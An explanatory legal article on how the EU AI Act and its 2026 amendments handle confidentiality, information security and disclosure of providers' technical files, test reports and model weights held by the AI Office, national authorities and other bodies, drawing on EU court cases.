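# Confidentiality and Information Security in the Enforcement of the EU AI Act

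## Who enforces the AI Act, and what information does enforcement produce?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. It applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. It takes many of its procedures from EU product-safety law, in which developers document how their product meets the rules and public authorities can ask to see the documentation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), revised the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and most lawyers treat it as part of the Act.

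Checking an AI developer requires reading information the developer would rather keep private, such as how it trained a model, what the model does when someone gets around its safeguards, and how the company protects itself against theft. Every official or outside expert who receives a copy could lose it. The seriousness of this risk depends on who receives which information, and that depends first on the distinction between models and systems.

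### Models and systems

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. SpringLex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* gives the legal definition, whose key phrase is "significant generality". An AI system is a product or service that uses AI. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and the language model that writes its answers is a general-purpose model. The same model might also be used in a bank's help desk or a law firm's search tool. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

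Some models carry extra duties because they present "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do damage across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, in its online edition of the Act, lists two ways a model can enter this category. First, the model can have "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Recital 111* describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, but the provider may try to rebut the presumption. Second, the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

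The Act's heavy duties for AI systems apply to those classed as "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. A system is also high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, hiring, policing, border control and the administration of justice. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must put its reasoning in writing, and national authorities can ask for it.

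Despite their similar names, systemic risk depends on how capable or far-reaching a model is, whereas high risk depends on what someone uses a system for. Even a very simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk.

### Who supervises what

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and no national authority shares that power. The Office has no separate legal existence. The Act's definitions equate it with the Commission, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Office is also short of staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the unit for models with systemic risk as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cited a report by the group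 Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for model supervision by 2030.

Member states are mostly responsible for enforcing the rules on AI systems. Each of the 27 countries must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks the AI systems on that country's market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that assess products. Both are "national competent authorities" under the Act.

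Suppose a firm in Lyon licenses a large language model from an American developer and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The Commission supervises the developer as provider of the model, and a French market surveillance authority supervises the firm as provider of the system. If the developer had built the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, because the 2026 amendment moved supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own model to the Office. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that EU institutions use.

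Several other bodies supervise nobody under the Act but may still see confidential material.

- Notified bodies are organisations with an official designation to assess whether products meet EU rules before sale, and they read a provider's technical file to do so. Not every high-risk product passes through one. Where product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises) in place of an outside assessment, the European Union preserved that choice in the 2026 amendment.
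- Fundamental-rights authorities, such as equality bodies, enforce EU law on matters like discrimination. They obtain documents under the Act by asking the market surveillance authority.
- The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states. It coordinates and advises.
- The scientific panel consists of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. Its members can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and the Office can appoint them to evaluate a model.

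### What enforcement collects

Most of the information that enforcement produces is technical documentation. For a model, this describes its design, training process, training data and the computing power used. For a high-risk system, it shows how the system meets each requirement. Much of this information is commercially valuable to competitors but of limited use to anyone else.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A good test report records which attempts worked. The same providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, and a description of those protections detailed enough to satisfy a regulator could also help a thief.

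Incident reports describe what went wrong after release. For AI systems, a "serious incident" is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A report written soon after the event may describe a weakness that the provider has not yet fixed.

Besides documents, authorities can, under certain conditions, access the model itself and its source code, the programs that engineers wrote to train or run it. Access to a model usually means sending it questions through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The evaluator learns how the model behaves, but the model stays on the provider's servers, so API access carries a much lower risk of theft than giving the evaluator a copy.

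A copy of the model weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, would matter most. A thief who had them could run the finished model on suitable hardware, without the provider watching, and could retrain it to remove its safeguards. A thief with only the source code would know a good deal about how the developer works but would still need the data and computing power to train a model.

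### How confidentiality fails

Information can escape from a public body in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

One is lawful disclosure. For instance, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have suitable confidentiality arrangements. The AI Office must also publish its decisions against the operators of systems it supervises, including the operators' names and the main content of the decisions, with regard for confidential information. A provider may still see such disclosure as a failure because its secret has spread further than it chose, and better computer security would not prevent this.

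The second is a leak by an insider. An official, a panel member or an employee of a notified body has permission to see a document and passes it on out of malice, for money, or by sending an email to the wrong address. The third is theft by an outsider, in which someone without permission breaks into a server or uses a stolen password. When a foreign intelligence service bribes an official, the case has elements of both. It seems more useful to count it as an insider leak, because the defences that might have stopped it (vetting, access logs, limits on who sees what) are defences against insiders.

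The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to steal protected information, including servers, laptops, email accounts, the contractors who maintain them, and the people who hold the passwords. Once a developer sends a file to the AI Office, an attacker could try to steal it through the Office's entry points as well as the developer's. The file's attack surface therefore grows with every recipient. The number of entry points is not very informative, however, because it leaves out what an attacker could reach through each one.

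Expected loss supplies what is missing. It is the chance that someone steals the information from a given holder, multiplied by the harm that the theft would do:

expected loss = probability of theft × harm from theft

The Act defines "risk" using the same two ingredients, probability and severity, but leaves open how to combine them. Some invented figures show why it matters to multiply them. If a developer has a 2% chance per year of losing its weights, and the harm would be €5 billion, its expected loss is €100 million a year. If a public authority with weaker defences has a 10% chance per year of losing a technical file on the same model, and the harm would be €20 million, its expected loss is €2 million a year. The authority is five times as likely to suffer a theft, but its expected loss is only 2% of the developer's. If the authority also held a copy of the weights, with the same 10%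 chance of theft, that copy alone would carry an expected loss of €500 million a year, five times the developer's.

Real inputs are much harder to find than invented ones. Nobody can observe the probability of a theft that has not happened, and there is no market price for the harm a hostile government or criminal group could do with a stolen model.

### When the rules start

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The deadline for older models comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which copies the consolidated law. The start date of the confidentiality duty comes from Article 113.

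| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; duty of confidentiality (Article 78); deadline for member states to designate their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models; most remaining rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
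| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III (hiring, policing and so on) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices |

Model providers thus had duties for a year before the Commission could compel anything from them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still received information from providers during that year and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and it intends to keep using these informal talks first. It reserves its formal powers, including information requests, model access and fines, for cases where talks are not enough.

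Most of the high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 but now apply later. The European Commission reported that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 target for the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow. Many countries were also slow to set up their authorities. Even after the new dates, a high-risk system that was already on the market will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. National authorities will therefore probably see few complete high-risk files before the end of 2027, and for now the AI Office is more likely to hold sensitive material.

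The table's start date for Article 78, 2 August 2025, conflicts with the popular reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, whose page on the article is headed "Comes into force 2 August 2026". That heading is a year late. Article 113(b) lists Article 78 among the provisions that apply from 2 August 2025, according to the original Official Journal wording reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. The 2026 amendment replaced points (a) and (c) of that list and added a point (d), but did not change point (b). artificialintelligenceact.eu's own *Article 113* page has the right date. The error is easy to make because the surrounding articles in the same chapter do start in August 2026, and the legislators gave Article 78 an earlier start. The year matters because Article 78 already bound the AI Office when providers shared information with it in informal dialogues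 between August 2025 and August 2026.

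## What does the Act's confidentiality article require?

Article 78 has five paragraphs, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that the 2026 amendment changed none of them. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the article's purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities. Authorities share files more readily when they can rely on each other to keep them secret. The companies described in those files also benefit, but they get less control over their information than they might expect.

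### Who must keep information confidential

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and every other person or organisation "involved in the application of this Regulation". That wording is broad enough to include members of the scientific panel and outside testers. Article 77(4) applies the same duty to fundamental-rights authorities. A company that runs an authority's email or cloud storage holds the authority's files but arguably takes no part in applying the Act. If so, only its contract and the general law oblige it to keep those files secret.

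The duty covers anything these bodies obtain in their work, including documents that a provider volunteers. Holders must protect five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
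- information classified under EU or national law.

Only the first of these interests is the company's own. Even if a provider were willing to have a report on how testers got past its model's safeguards published, the authority would still have to consider national security before releasing it.

Paragraph 1 exempts the situations in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943, from its protection of trade secrets. The best known exemption covers whistleblowers, who may reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity if they act to protect the general public interest. Article 87 of the AI Act separately applies the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. The exception in Article 78 applies only to the protection of trade secrets, so an official who leaked a technical file to expose a provider's misconduct might have a defence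 to a trade secrets complaint but still breach the article by damaging an investigation.

The whole duty applies "in accordance with Union or national law". Its force therefore depends partly on the 27 member states' rules on official secrecy, including their rules on which breaches are crimes.

### How much authorities may ask for

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing "the risk posed by AI systems" and for using their powers under the Act and under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. This is most sensibly read to mean that the data must be strictly necessary for the task in hand, whether that is assessing a system's risk or using another of the Act's powers. A court would almost certainly reject a reading that required every request to serve both purposes. That reading fits models badly, because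 a question about how a developer trained its model may have nothing to do with any particular AI system. The AI Office could then hardly ever question a model provider, although Article 91 gives the Commission the power to do so.

The opposite reading, in which paragraph 2 covers only AI systems, is riskier for providers because it leaves requests about models to the looser wording of Article 91. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep anyway, plus any additional information "necessary", rather than "strictly necessary", for assessing compliance. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) solve part of the problem by applying Article 78's confidentiality obligations to information obtained under the articles that set out model providers' duties. The obligations to store information securely and delete it clearly concern information that an authority has already obtained.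 The limit on what an authority may request applies before it obtains the information, so the cross-references may not extend that limit to models.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine, supports applying all of paragraph 2 to models. It extends that paragraph to the independent experts who evaluate models for the Commission, and it would be odd to bind those experts to a rule that did not bind the Office they work for.

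### Security and deletion

Authorities must protect the information they obtain with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". The Act sets no minimum standard for these measures, though other laws contain detailed security rules for public bodies. What counts as "adequate" presumably depends on the harm a theft would do, so an authority should guard a copy of a model's weights far more closely than a user manual.

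The word "effective" could be more demanding, because a provider whose file was stolen might argue that the theft proves the measures were ineffective. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument under EU data protection law in Case C-340/21 (2023), after hackers took taxpayers' data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to show its security was adequate. The first holding would probably apply to Article 78. The second is less certain to apply, because it rests on a principle of accountability that data protection law states explicitly and Article 78 does not.

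Paragraph 2 also requires authorities to delete data once it is "no longer needed" for its original purpose. The authority alone decides when that is, and the provider has no right to be told that the data has been deleted. The European Commission could defend keeping a file for a long time, because its implementing rules give it five years from a provider's breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and a court case stops it. If the AI Office obtained evidence of a breach in autumn 2026, it could therefore argue for keeping it until 2036, and the evidence would be at risk of theft throughout. The duty covers "the data collected", which plainly includes the provider's own files. It is less clear that it includes an official's memo summarising them, which a thief might find easier to use than the files themselves.

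All these duties bind "authorities". Notified bodies, which are often private companies, have their own confidentiality and cybersecurity requirements under Article 31 of the Act.

### Passing information on

Under paragraph 3, an authority that has received information in confidence from another authority must consult both the originating authority and the deployer before disclosing it. This rule applies only if police, border, immigration or asylum authorities are using a high-risk system for biometrics, law enforcement or migration control, and only if disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. It does not cover a technical file on a hiring tool or documents about a general-purpose model. The provider has no right to be consulted in any of these cases.

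Paragraph 3 itself requires only consultation about disclosures that would endanger national security. The ban on such disclosures comes from paragraph 1, which still applies. The consultation gives the authority that knows the case best a chance to point out the danger.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected products, handles the same problem differently. Its confidentiality article, reproduced online by the law firm Hannes Snellman, applies from 11 December 2027.

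| | AI Act, Article 78 | Cyber Resilience Act's confidentiality article |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for disclosing another authority's information | Prior consultation | Prior agreement |
| Whose voice counts | Originating authority and deployer | Originating market surveillance authority |
| Cases covered | Certain police and migration systems, where disclosure would jeopardise security | All information that market surveillance authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission |
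| Limit on the data authorities request | "Strictly necessary" | None |
| Duties of cybersecurity and deletion | Yes | None |

An authority whose agreement is required can block a disclosure, whereas one that must only be consulted can be overruled. If a German authority sends its French counterpart a confidential file on a hiring tool, the AI Act lets the French authority disclose part of it without asking, provided that paragraph 1 allows the disclosure. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's wording, the German authority could refuse. Neither law lets the company concerned block the disclosure. The EU adopted both laws in 2024, so their age doesn't explain the difference. The AI Act is stronger than the Cyber Resilience Act on how authorities collect and store information, but weaker on who controls it afterwards.

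Paragraph 4 preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, as well as people's duties to provide information under national criminal law. It creates no new right to share information, but other articles do. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a non-compliant system on the market outside its own country must inform the Commission and the other member states. If the company then fails to fix the problem and the authority restricts or withdraws the system, the authority must notify them with "all available details", including the nature of the fault and the company's arguments. The other 26 governments can therefore receive a description of the system's weaknesses from one country's investigation.

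Under paragraph 5, sharing confidential information with regulators outside the EU must be necessary, comply with international and trade agreements, and be covered by an arrangement guaranteeing "an adequate level of confidentiality". The paragraph does not mention computer security, so a foreign regulator with strict secrecy laws but badly protected servers could arguably qualify. It also does not require anyone to tell the provider about the sharing.

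### Professional secrecy and requests from the public

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) also forbids members of EU institutions and committees, officials and other EU staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about businesses. The duty continues after they leave, so an AI Office employee who goes to work for a developer may not tell the new employer what its rivals' files contained. Under the European Commission's implementing rules, the independent experts who evaluate models must also comply with Article 339. Staff of national authorities are bound by their own countries' secrecy laws.

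Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 also gives any EU citizen, resident or company registered in the EU a right to see documents the Commission holds, without giving a reason for the request. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If a document came from a company and it is unclear whether an exception applies, the Commission must consult the company first. It can also release only part of a document.

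If a journalist asked for a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards, the Commission would probably refuse on grounds of public security. A request for the number of models the AI Office had evaluated would be much more likely to succeed. For competition investigations, the Court of Justice has accepted a general presumption that releasing the file would do harm, so the Commission does not have to justify withholding each document. It is not yet settled whether the same presumption will apply to AI Act files. This regulation does not cover national authorities, which follow their own countries' access laws, so a document that can be withheld in one country might have to be released in another.

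### Stopping a disclosure in advance

Two competition cases largely determine what a company can do when it learns that the Commission plans to pass on its documents. In the first, a company called ECS complained to the Commission about the chemicals maker AKZO. As Stuart, in *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission*, recounts, the Commission obtained documents from AKZO's offices, and AKZO identified the confidential ones. The Commission gave some of these to ECS anyway and told AKZO four days later. In 1986 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision (Case 53/85). Lawyers call the steps it laid down the *AKZO Procedure*:

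1. The Commission, which has the power to decide whether a document contains business secrets, lets the company state its views.
2. If it still wants to disclose the document, it adopts a decision with reasons and notifies the company.
3. Before handing anything over, it gives the company an opportunity to go to court.

The second case, the European Court of Justice's *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), concerned documents that were to be passed to a national government. SEP generated electricity in the Netherlands, where Gasunie had a near-monopoly on gas. The Dutch state owned half of Gasunie, and the Minister for Economic Affairs had to approve its basic sales policy. In 1989 SEP signed its first gas contract with another supplier, Norway's Statoil. The Commission, which was investigating SEP's dealings with Gasunie,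 demanded a copy of the contract.

SEP's main worry was that Statoil's prices and terms might then reach the people who decided how Gasunie competed with Statoil. The competition rules of the time required the Commission to send its most important documents to national authorities, which in the Netherlands included the ministry department that dealt with Gasunie. SEP added that the ministry rotated its staff between departments.

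A lower court had dismissed this fear because the law forbade national officials to disclose the contract or use it for another purpose. The Court of Justice disagreed, saying that officials who had read the contract could not be expected to suffer "acute amnesia", a phrase it took from an earlier judgment, if they later had to set Gasunie's commercial policy. SEP still lost its appeal, because giving the contract to the Commission did not mean that the Commission could pass it on. If a company plausibly claims that a document must be kept confidential from national authorities, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision, which the company can challenge, before sharing the document with them.

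This problem could easily recur under the AI Act. A government may regulate AI companies and also fund one of them. An official who has read how a foreign rival trains its models could help the national company without leaking any documents, and computer security would not prevent this. Article 75a(8) of the Act limits the AI Office's use of information about the systems it supervises to the purposes of the Act, but the European Court of Justice found the same kind of rule insufficient in SEP.

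The AI Act also leaves little time for the procedure that the Court prescribed. Article 75(3) gives the AI Office 30 days to answer a national authority that needs information about a model to finish investigating a high-risk system, but a company normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a decision. The Court based its ruling in SEP on a general principle of EU law, so the ruling should apply here even though Article 75(3) does not mention it. A provider would be wise to object to onward transfer when it first submits a sensitive document.

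SEP offers less support for resisting the original request. The company had argued that the Commission did not need the contract, and that the lower court had set the bar too low by requiring only a "correlation" between the request and the suspected infringement. The Court rejected this argument too. The words "strictly necessary" in Article 78 ought to require more than a correlation, but judges used to giving the Commission this much discretion may not read them very strictly.

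The European Commission's implementing rules now contain a version of the AKZO procedure for proceedings that could lead to a fine on a model provider. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must tell the company what it intends to disclose and allow one week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision, and must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material. It may also set a deadline for companies to mark their secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If a company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

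The same rules allow the Commission to disclose even genuine business secrets where there is "an overriding interest". This is hard to reconcile with *British-American Tobacco Company Ltd and R J Reynolds Industries Inc v Commission* (1987), in which the Court held that complainants may not receive documents containing business secrets under any circumstances. The limits of this "overriding interest" matter because the AI Act lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about the model's provider, and some of these companies will be the provider's competitors.

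A week is also very little time to get a court order. In *Postbank NV v Commission of the European Communities* (Court of First Instance, 1996), the Dutch bank Postbank applied on 22 October 1994 to suspend a Commission decision and obtained a partial suspension on 1 December, 40 days later. The Commission had sent two utility companies its written case against a group of Dutch banks, on condition that they did not use it in court. In September 1994 it dropped the condition, and the utilities sent the document to a court in Amsterdam the same day. Postbank found out four days later by ordinary mail. Even after the suspension, the utilities produced the document at a hearing. The Amsterdam court disregarded it in its judgment, which helped the banks in that lawsuit, but the document was no longer secret.

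The final judgment in Postbank held that professional secrecy does not require the Commission to forbid companies to use its documents in national courts. But the Commission must hear the company whose secrets are at stake and take precautions, such as telling the court which passages are confidential.

Courts seem more willing to intervene when the Commission is about to disclose a document to outsiders than when its officials only want to read it. In one case, a company objected to the Commission reading documents that might be legally privileged. In an interim order reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the judge found no urgency because the Commission had undertaken not to let third parties see them.

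### Compensation and penalties after a leak

A company whose confidential information has been disclosed can sue for damages under Article 340 TFEU, which makes the EU liable for harm caused by its institutions and staff. The company must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. The best-known case on confidentiality is *Adams v Commission* (Case 145/83, 1985). Stanley Adams, an executive at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had secretly given the Commission evidence against his employer. The Commission later gave Roche documents that helped the company identify him, and failed to warn him that Roche might pursue him in Switzerland, where he was arrested. The Court held the Commission liable for only half of his losses because he had not done enough to protect himself.

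If a national authority is at fault, the company sues in that country's courts, under national law or under the principle that member states must pay for serious breaches of EU law. The Trade Secrets Directive also lets a company seek an injunction against a competitor that has unlawfully obtained its secrets, but an injunction is of little use against a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous online post.

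Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. If a developer, the AI Office and three national authorities all held the same file when a copy appeared for sale, the developer would have to show that one of the others lost it, and which one. Sharing a secret more widely therefore makes theft easier and compensation less likely.

The Act itself sets penalties for few of the holders. Member states' fines under Article 99 apply to "operators", such as providers and deployers, and to notified bodies. Article 100 lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine EU institutions, but only for banned AI practices and AI systems that break the rules, so it doesn't cover leaks of somebody else's documents. Article 101 applies only to model providers.

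| Who leaked or lost the information | Where a company can claim damages | Penalty under the AI Act or its implementing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, including the AI Office | EU courts, under Article 340 TFEU | None |
| National authority | National courts | None |
| Notified body | National courts | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower figure for small firms), for breaching its duties under Article 31 |
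| Independent expert evaluating a model | Depends on the contract and on whether the EU is responsible for the expert's acts | Commission may end the appointment |

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Officials may face disciplinary or criminal proceedings, and the Commission can take a member state to court if its authority persistently fails to protect data. But under the Act itself, a small private testing company risks a heavier penalty for carelessness than the AI Office does, although the Office may hold far more dangerous information.

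### Secrecy as a shield for providers

Some critics think Article 78 protects companies too much. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci argues that it holds regulators to a high and undefined test, "strictly necessary", while companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. Authorities may have to go to court before they can see relevant material, and in the meantime providers can redact documents or refuse to supply them. He contrasts this with *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), a data protection case about a credit-scoring company that withheld its method. The Court of Justice held that an authority or a court, not the company, must decide whether secrecy should prevail. Gauci wants to require companies to prove the harm disclosure would do and to give them 30 days to justify their claims.

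His reading of Article 78 is partly mistaken. He quotes it as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words are not in the article. More importantly, Article 78 restricts what authorities may do with information and gives providers no right to withhold it. Article 91 requires a model provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to do so. In SEP, likewise, the company had to produce its contract but could argue about secrecy when the Commission wanted to pass it on. Gauci's point about delay is stronger. A provider can dispute whether a request is strictly necessary, and a vaguer test may prolong the dispute.

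Confidentiality can make disclosure easier, because a company has less reason to resist a regulator that will keep its secrets. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, discusses this idea as "qualified transparency", in which oversight bodies see what the public cannot. This addresses the worry that regulators will lack information, but the public must still rely on regulators whose work it can seldom check. Publishing decisions would help, and the 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to do so for the AI systems it supervises. When the Commission fines providers of general-purpose models, however, Article 101 requires it only to inform the AI Board, "as appropriate".

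## What documents can the AI Office demand from developers of general-purpose models?

Most of the documents that the AI Office can demand exist before it asks for them. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, but the provider only has to hand it over on request.

### What every provider must hold

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of this documentation. The provider must describe:

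- the model's intended tasks, release date, licence and rules on acceptable use
- its architecture (how its parts fit together) and its number of parameters, which is roughly the number of weights
- how the provider trained it, including the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the training and testing data: what kind, how much, where it came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned it
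- the computing power and time that training took, and the known or estimated energy use.

A competitor would probably learn most from the reasons for a model's design choices, because a candid account would show which approaches the developer tried and dropped. Annex XI does not require model weights or source code, which fall under the Commission's separate power to evaluate models.

Article 53 also requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, give information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the content used in training. The Commission's template for that summary covers the main data collections, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write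 the technical documentation unless the model presents systemic risk.

Article 54 normally requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release. The representative may be the provider's own subsidiary or a firm that represents many developers for a fee. A copy of an American developer's documentation may therefore be on another private company's computers before the AI Office requests anything.

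### Extra records for models with systemic risk

Article 55 gives providers of the most capable models four further duties, each of which produces records that would be more dangerous if leaked than a description of the model's architecture.

The provider must evaluate the model and document its adversarial testing. Annex XI requires a detailed description of the methods, the results and any changes the provider made to the model's behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An assessment of biological risk has to explain how the model could help someone make a weapon.

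The third duty is to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The last is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Article 55 does not specify what documents would prove that this protection is adequate. One official might accept a two-page outline, while another might want the results of penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break into the company's network. Article 91 probably allows the Office to ask for either, if it can explain why.

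### What signatories send unprompted

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission endorsed in 2025. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

For ordinary technical documentation, the Code follows the Act. The company fills in a standard form and provides it only on request. The Code's safety and security chapter, however, commits signatories to sending documents without being asked.

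| Document | Main contents | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | How the company assesses systemic risks, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it plans | Within five business days of the company adopting or updating it |
| Model report | Why the company considers the release acceptable, with evaluation results and its safety and security measures | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report |
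| Incident report | What happened, who suffered harm, the likely cause and the company's response | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, with follow-up reports until the case closes |

Along with its conclusions, the company must include in its model report at least five randomly chosen examples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can judge the results for itself. If the evaluation measured how much the model helps with cyberattacks, these examples could include working attack code.

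The Code lets signatories publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports, leaving out whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The copies they give the Office must be complete, except for redactions required by national security law. An American developer might have to make such redactions if its government had classified some results of a model evaluation on nuclear weapons. Comparing the public version with the Office's therefore gives a fairly good idea of what a signatory considers too dangerous or too valuable to publish, and a thief with both could find those passages quickly.

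Under the Code, a company may send a document to the Office through a sufficiently secure channel that the Office specifies, or provide a link if the document is already public. The same chapter lists detailed measures for protecting model weights but has no comparable list for the reports, so their security in transit depends on the channel the Office chooses.

Signing the Code does not limit what the Office can ask for later. Companies that refuse to sign may face more questions, since the Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that it would know less about how they comply. It is also not always clear how the Code relates to the Act. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to excuse providers from recording some of the energy use that the Act requires them to document, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines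 assisting AI Act implementation*.

### How a formal request works

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, but it does not have to. Such talks had limited success before the Office could compel providers to share information. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information. An invitation to a structured dialogue is also one of the steps that restart the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine.

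The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The statement of purpose protects the provider, because without it the provider could not argue that a question went beyond what the Office needed. The Commission can also make a request on behalf of the scientific panel.

Article 91 sets no minimum deadline. By comparison, a company that receives the Commission's preliminary findings in a case that could lead to a fine has at least 21 days to respond. The provider can request an extension before the deadline passes, and the Commission then weighs the reasons against the effect on its investigation. Too short a deadline could harm security as well as fairness, because a rushed company may send a whole folder instead of the two relevant pages.

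The provider or its representative must then supply the information. A lawyer may send the answer, but the client remains responsible for any mistakes. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, recommends in its note on the new powers that they check their documents for consistency and set up procedures for legal review and accuracy checks. This is sensible advice, but following it means that copies of the file circulate among the company's lawyers and compliance staff.

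Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as refusals, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is the same as for breaking the Act's main rules, so a company that omits an unfavourable test result from its reply risks as large a fine as one that never ran the test.

EU competition law suggests two limits on what the Office can demand, although no court has yet applied them to Article 91. In *Orkem* (Case 374/87, 1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents from a company but may not force it to admit an infringement. The Office could presumably ask which tests a developer ran before releasing a model, but not ask it to agree that the tests were inadequate. The Court has also protected a company's communications with independent lawyers about its defence, but not with its in-house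 lawyers. The Office could therefore obtain an internal memo in which an in-house lawyer lists the weaknesses of the company's security.

### How documents reach the Commission

Article 14 of the European Commission's implementing rules governs how documents are transmitted. Those rules formally concern model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine, so they might not cover other requests. But Article 14 refers to "documents or any other information", and it would be odd for the Office to run a separate channel for ordinary requests.

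Companies must send documents digitally and sign them with a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect in the EU as a handwritten one. The signature lets the Commission check who signed the document and whether anyone has altered it since. It does not stop someone who intercepts the file from reading it. That would require encryption, which Article 14 does not mention, but the Commission may issue technical specifications for transmission and could require encryption in them.

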